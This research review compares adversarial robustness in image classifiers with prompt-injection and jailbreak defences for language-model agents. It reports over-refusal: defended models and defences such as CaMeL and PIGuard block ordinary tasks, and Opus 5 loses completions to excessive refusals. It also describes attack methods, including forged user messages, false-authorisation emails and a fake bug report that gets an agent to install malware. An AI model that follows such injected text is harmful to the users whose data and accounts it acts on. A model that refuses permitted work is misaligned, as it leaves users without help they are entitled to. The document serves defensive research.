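The lesson from computer vision depends on three features of image classification that language tasks only partly share. A small change to a picture leaves the correct label the same, gradients can be used to find damaging changes with little computation, and a program can check whether an attack has worked. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on the retests of image defences. The paper warns that another decade of research could bring little real progress, because even the simple pixel problem remains largely unsolved.

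### One word can change the right response

Adversarial training for images attaches the original label to every altered picture. If $y(x)$ is the correct response to an input $x$, this assumes that:

$$y(x')=y(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in N(x)$$

The assumption holds for nearly all small pixel changes, although Bartoldson and colleagues found some attacked pictures that no longer showed the original object. It fails easily for text. Suppose a user gives an email assistant one of these instructions:

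- Check my expense emails and list the ones due today.
- Check my expense emails and confirm the ones due today.

The number of changed words in an instruction is a poor guide to whether the right response has changed. Suppose an inbox contains a message from the finance department asking for confirmation by this evening. If the user wrote "confirm", the assistant should send the confirmation, but if the user wrote "list", it should only report the message. A developer who put both instructions in one perturbation set and trained for a single response would teach the assistant to get one of them wrong. A Finnish translation of either instruction may share no words with the original but should get the same response.

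Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested models on situations like this. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other was neutral. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those with the false claim. Meta-SecAlign, the same model after training on template injections, replied to 85.1% and 88.2%. Both models replied in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised replies.

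The emails contained none of the blunt commands found in injection templates. Going by the lesson from computer vision, we would therefore expect the training to offer little protection, but not to make unauthorised replies more common.

Unlike image attacks, jailbreaks have no correct label to preserve, and Rando and colleagues note that researchers usually let the attacker send anything. Some researchers think jailbreaks are a simpler problem than image classification because the developer only has to prevent one kind of output. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same harmful knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. When attacks are unlimited, some successes also mean little, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

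Prompt injection has more structure than image attacks when the model receives a reliable label for untrusted text. The SecPO loss relies on the rule that the right response is the one the model would have given without the injection, and this rule applies even when the injection changes the input a lot. Chen and colleagues found that their defence still reduced attack success when the injection closely resembled the user's task. In one case, the user asked for a patient's diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against their Qwen model, compared with 55.1% after template training and 58.8% with no defence.

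Rando and colleagues recommend working on formal, well-defined subproblems like the pixel limit. Injection with trust labels is close to being one, but the rule of ignoring instructions in untrusted text fails when that text should affect what the agent does. For example, a checkout page may tell a shopping agent to log in first, and an agent that ignores the page can't complete the purchase. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model follow such instructions only when they are consistent with the user's request.

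### Searching over text

A gradient search over pixels makes a classifier fail by directly raising its loss on the correct label. No formula measures the harm in a piece of text, so gradient attacks on language models usually optimise for a substitute, such as getting the reply to open with agreement. Tokens are also discrete, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping one for another. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues described gradient search over tokens as close to random and observed that, unlike in vision, the best attacks often came from human experts.

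Programs have since become much stronger, and GPT-Red did far better than the average human attack in OpenAI's test. Most of the successful programs use a language model to write and revise the attack instead of following gradients, so discrete tokens are now less of an obstacle. But none of these studies has evidence like Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 random restarts to suggest that the search comes close to the worst input.

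The strength of such a search also depends on which language models will help write injections. Chen and colleagues report that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse, while some Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still comply. They suggest that developers with authorised access to stronger attack models could use them to train better defences. Developers would keep that advantage only while the models that help outsiders remained weaker.

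In vision, training on a stronger attack usually gave a more robust network. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail for agents. They collected successful injections from two attacker programs trained with reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and trained small models to resist them. PISmith had broken more of the training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models (68.75% compared with 33.39% on Qwen3 4B). For each trained defender, the table gives the success rate of the most effective of three held-out attacks. The last column is for an attacker that He and colleagues designed.

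| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation of safe actions | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe actions | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. But with only 40 test cases, the gap is eight cases in the first row and one or two in the others, so most of the evidence comes from a single comparison.

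He and colleagues think that both older attackers had settled on a few strategies and kept rewording them. Their own attacker earns extra reward when an attack succeeds and a language-model grader judges that the attacker's earlier strategies do not explain the success. Its attacks produced the most robust defender in every row. It also broke more training tasks and supplied more examples than the other two, so variety may not be the only reason. The result fits Hu and colleagues' argument that coverage matters as well as search. Coverage is a smaller problem for images when only small pixel changes are permitted.

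### Judges that make mistakes

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing two labels. For jailbreaks, most studies use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. The judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge, so that a harmful reply is labelled harmless. A defence may also miss the same harmful replies as the judge. A developer who used the same judge as an output filter would get a perfect score, because the filter would block every reply the judge could label harmful.

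*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 labels verified by people, and reports that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. Earlier checks had found high agreement with people, but had not allowed for differences in how models write or for the way attacks distort replies. The judges' mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks.

These mistakes matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags a random 1% of its replies as harmful. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of appearing to succeed at least once. A search that keeps whatever the judge scores highest will tend to select these errors. If the search is part of adversarial training, the model then trains on inputs that trigger the judge's errors rather than ones that cause harm. PGD on images avoids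 this problem because it computes the loss exactly.

Attacks on agents are often easier to score, since a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. But even a correct score may be hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues note that companies update their models without notice, often to block a newly reported attack.

### Refused and unfinished tasks

An image classifier has to choose a label, so its accuracy under attack falls both when attacks succeed and when the defence has damaged its general ability. The attack success rate used for language models measures only the attacks, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately, and no single test covers everything people do with these models.

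*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to expose this loss of usefulness. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so a defence can ignore every outside instruction and the agent can still do nearly as well. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require a change of plan, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table gives results for GPT-4o under one fixed attack template. DRIFT and CaMeL restrict the agent to a plan made in advance, but DRIFT can approve later changes.

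| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

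The defences that blocked nearly all the attacks also kept the agent from doing much of its work. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but during an attack it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the agent needed.

Some newer models may show a similar loss in task performance without any added defence. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of AgentDyn's tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0%, while the small open model Qwen3.6 27B completed 71.7% with no defence training. They found that excessive refusals contributed substantially to Opus 5's lower score. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons in vision, where researchers trained the same network with and without attacks. Outsiders have no version of Opus 5 without its security training to compare it with, and Opus 5 completed only one task fewer than Qwen.

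Controlled comparisons confirm that defence training can severely reduce agents' ability to complete tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), undefended agents completed between 50.5% and 86.6% of their tasks, and defence-trained ones between 1.0% and 80.4%. The share of valid first actions fell from about 97% to between 23% and 54%. Suspicion of tool output can't explain this drop, because the agents had not yet read any. In tests by He and colleagues, a Llama model completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks before training on the two older attackers' injections, and between 15.5% and 29.9% afterwards.

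He and colleagues trace part of this loss to the reward. An agent that resists the injection but stops halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys it, so the training does not indicate which decision was wrong. They added a score for each token $y_j$ that the agent writes:

$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^-,y_{<j})}$$

$H'$ is everything the agent has seen, including the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is what it has written so far. The added text $z^+$ tells the model to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ tells it to obey. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with $z^+$ and 0.2 with $z^-$, its score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. This training, combined with training the agent to check outside text for instructions before it acts, raised Llama's completion rate to 41.2%, slightly above its original level.

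The amount of useful work a model loses when it is made robust can therefore shrink, as the loss of accuracy did in vision with better methods and more data. But He and colleagues measured usefulness on AgentDojo, where few tasks depend on outside instructions. SecPO's result on AgentDyn, where the defended model completed as many tasks as the original, is better evidence that a robust model can remain useful.

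Jailbreak defences can make models refuse harmless requests, mainly those that resemble harmful ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports consistently more over-refusal on XSTest, whose requests sound dangerous, than on ordinary conversations. As with the two expense instructions, a defence that reacts to wording will treat similar requests alike.

### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some errors would remain even with perfect training. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the statement is true, the agent should pay. If an attacker invented it, the agent should not. When the agent has no way to check, it sees exactly the same thing in both situations, so it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both:

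$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks a genuine refund}}=1$$

At least one of these error rates is 50% or more, whatever the agent's policy. The agent can pay fewer attackers only by blocking more genuine refunds. Training can't help, because a model can respond only to what it observes.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem applies only where two such situations exist, and that it does not prove they exist in every deployment. An agent that could look up approvals in a trusted record could tell the two situations apart. The limit therefore comes from missing information, and a human clerk with the same information would face it too. They also make a stronger claim, that attackers can always invent a new context, while each method of checking covers only some contexts. This is plausible for an agent with wide powers and little supervision,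 but it is a prediction and does not follow from the theorem.

Their experiments show that current models fail well before reaching this limit. An attacker model rewrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacker most commonly forged an earlier message from the user. But the user's real instructions reached the agent separately, so a system that tracked the source of each text could have treated the forgery as an unverified claim.

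Clearer instructions also helped. In another test, an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one they had not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of scenarios, but never did so when the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval.

### Limiting what an injection can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not depend on a model's ability to recognise an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes how it works:

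1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text.
4. The interpreter labels each extracted value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

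An injection can mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to the program, however the attacker words it. The defence therefore doesn't rely on anyone having found the worst input. The labels also protect against some misuse of permitted tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An ordinary sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) would let it email private data to an attacker, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from. An attacker could still supply a false value, such as an invented product rating, if the policy lets the program use it.

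How much this design limits an agent depends on the task. In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3 4B from 33.3% to 1.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 61.9% to 57.7%. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. AgentDyn is an extreme test because every task requires the agent to change its plan in a way CaMeL doesn't allow. Most real workloads probably include some tasks that require this and some that don't.

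More flexible rules may interfere less with ordinary tasks. In *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer defence with seven custom rules reduced attack success to 0% and had little effect on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. But the rules targeted risks in that benchmark, and the test reran existing attacks, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

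Chen and colleagues see their results as evidence against the view that nobody can rely on a model for security. They write that "a model alone can be very robust", but they do not consider prompt injection solved. They recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes, and point out that sandboxes have failed too.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian less than it seems. SecPO assumes that the agent knows which text to trust, and it excludes the cases the impossibility argument relies on, where the agent has to work this out from context. Both teams expect future attacks to look more like ordinary deception. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that contains no instructions but leads an agent to install the attacker's software as a fix. Even if the report were labelled as untrusted, the agent would not know from the label whether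 the bug was real, and a human programmer could make the same mistake.
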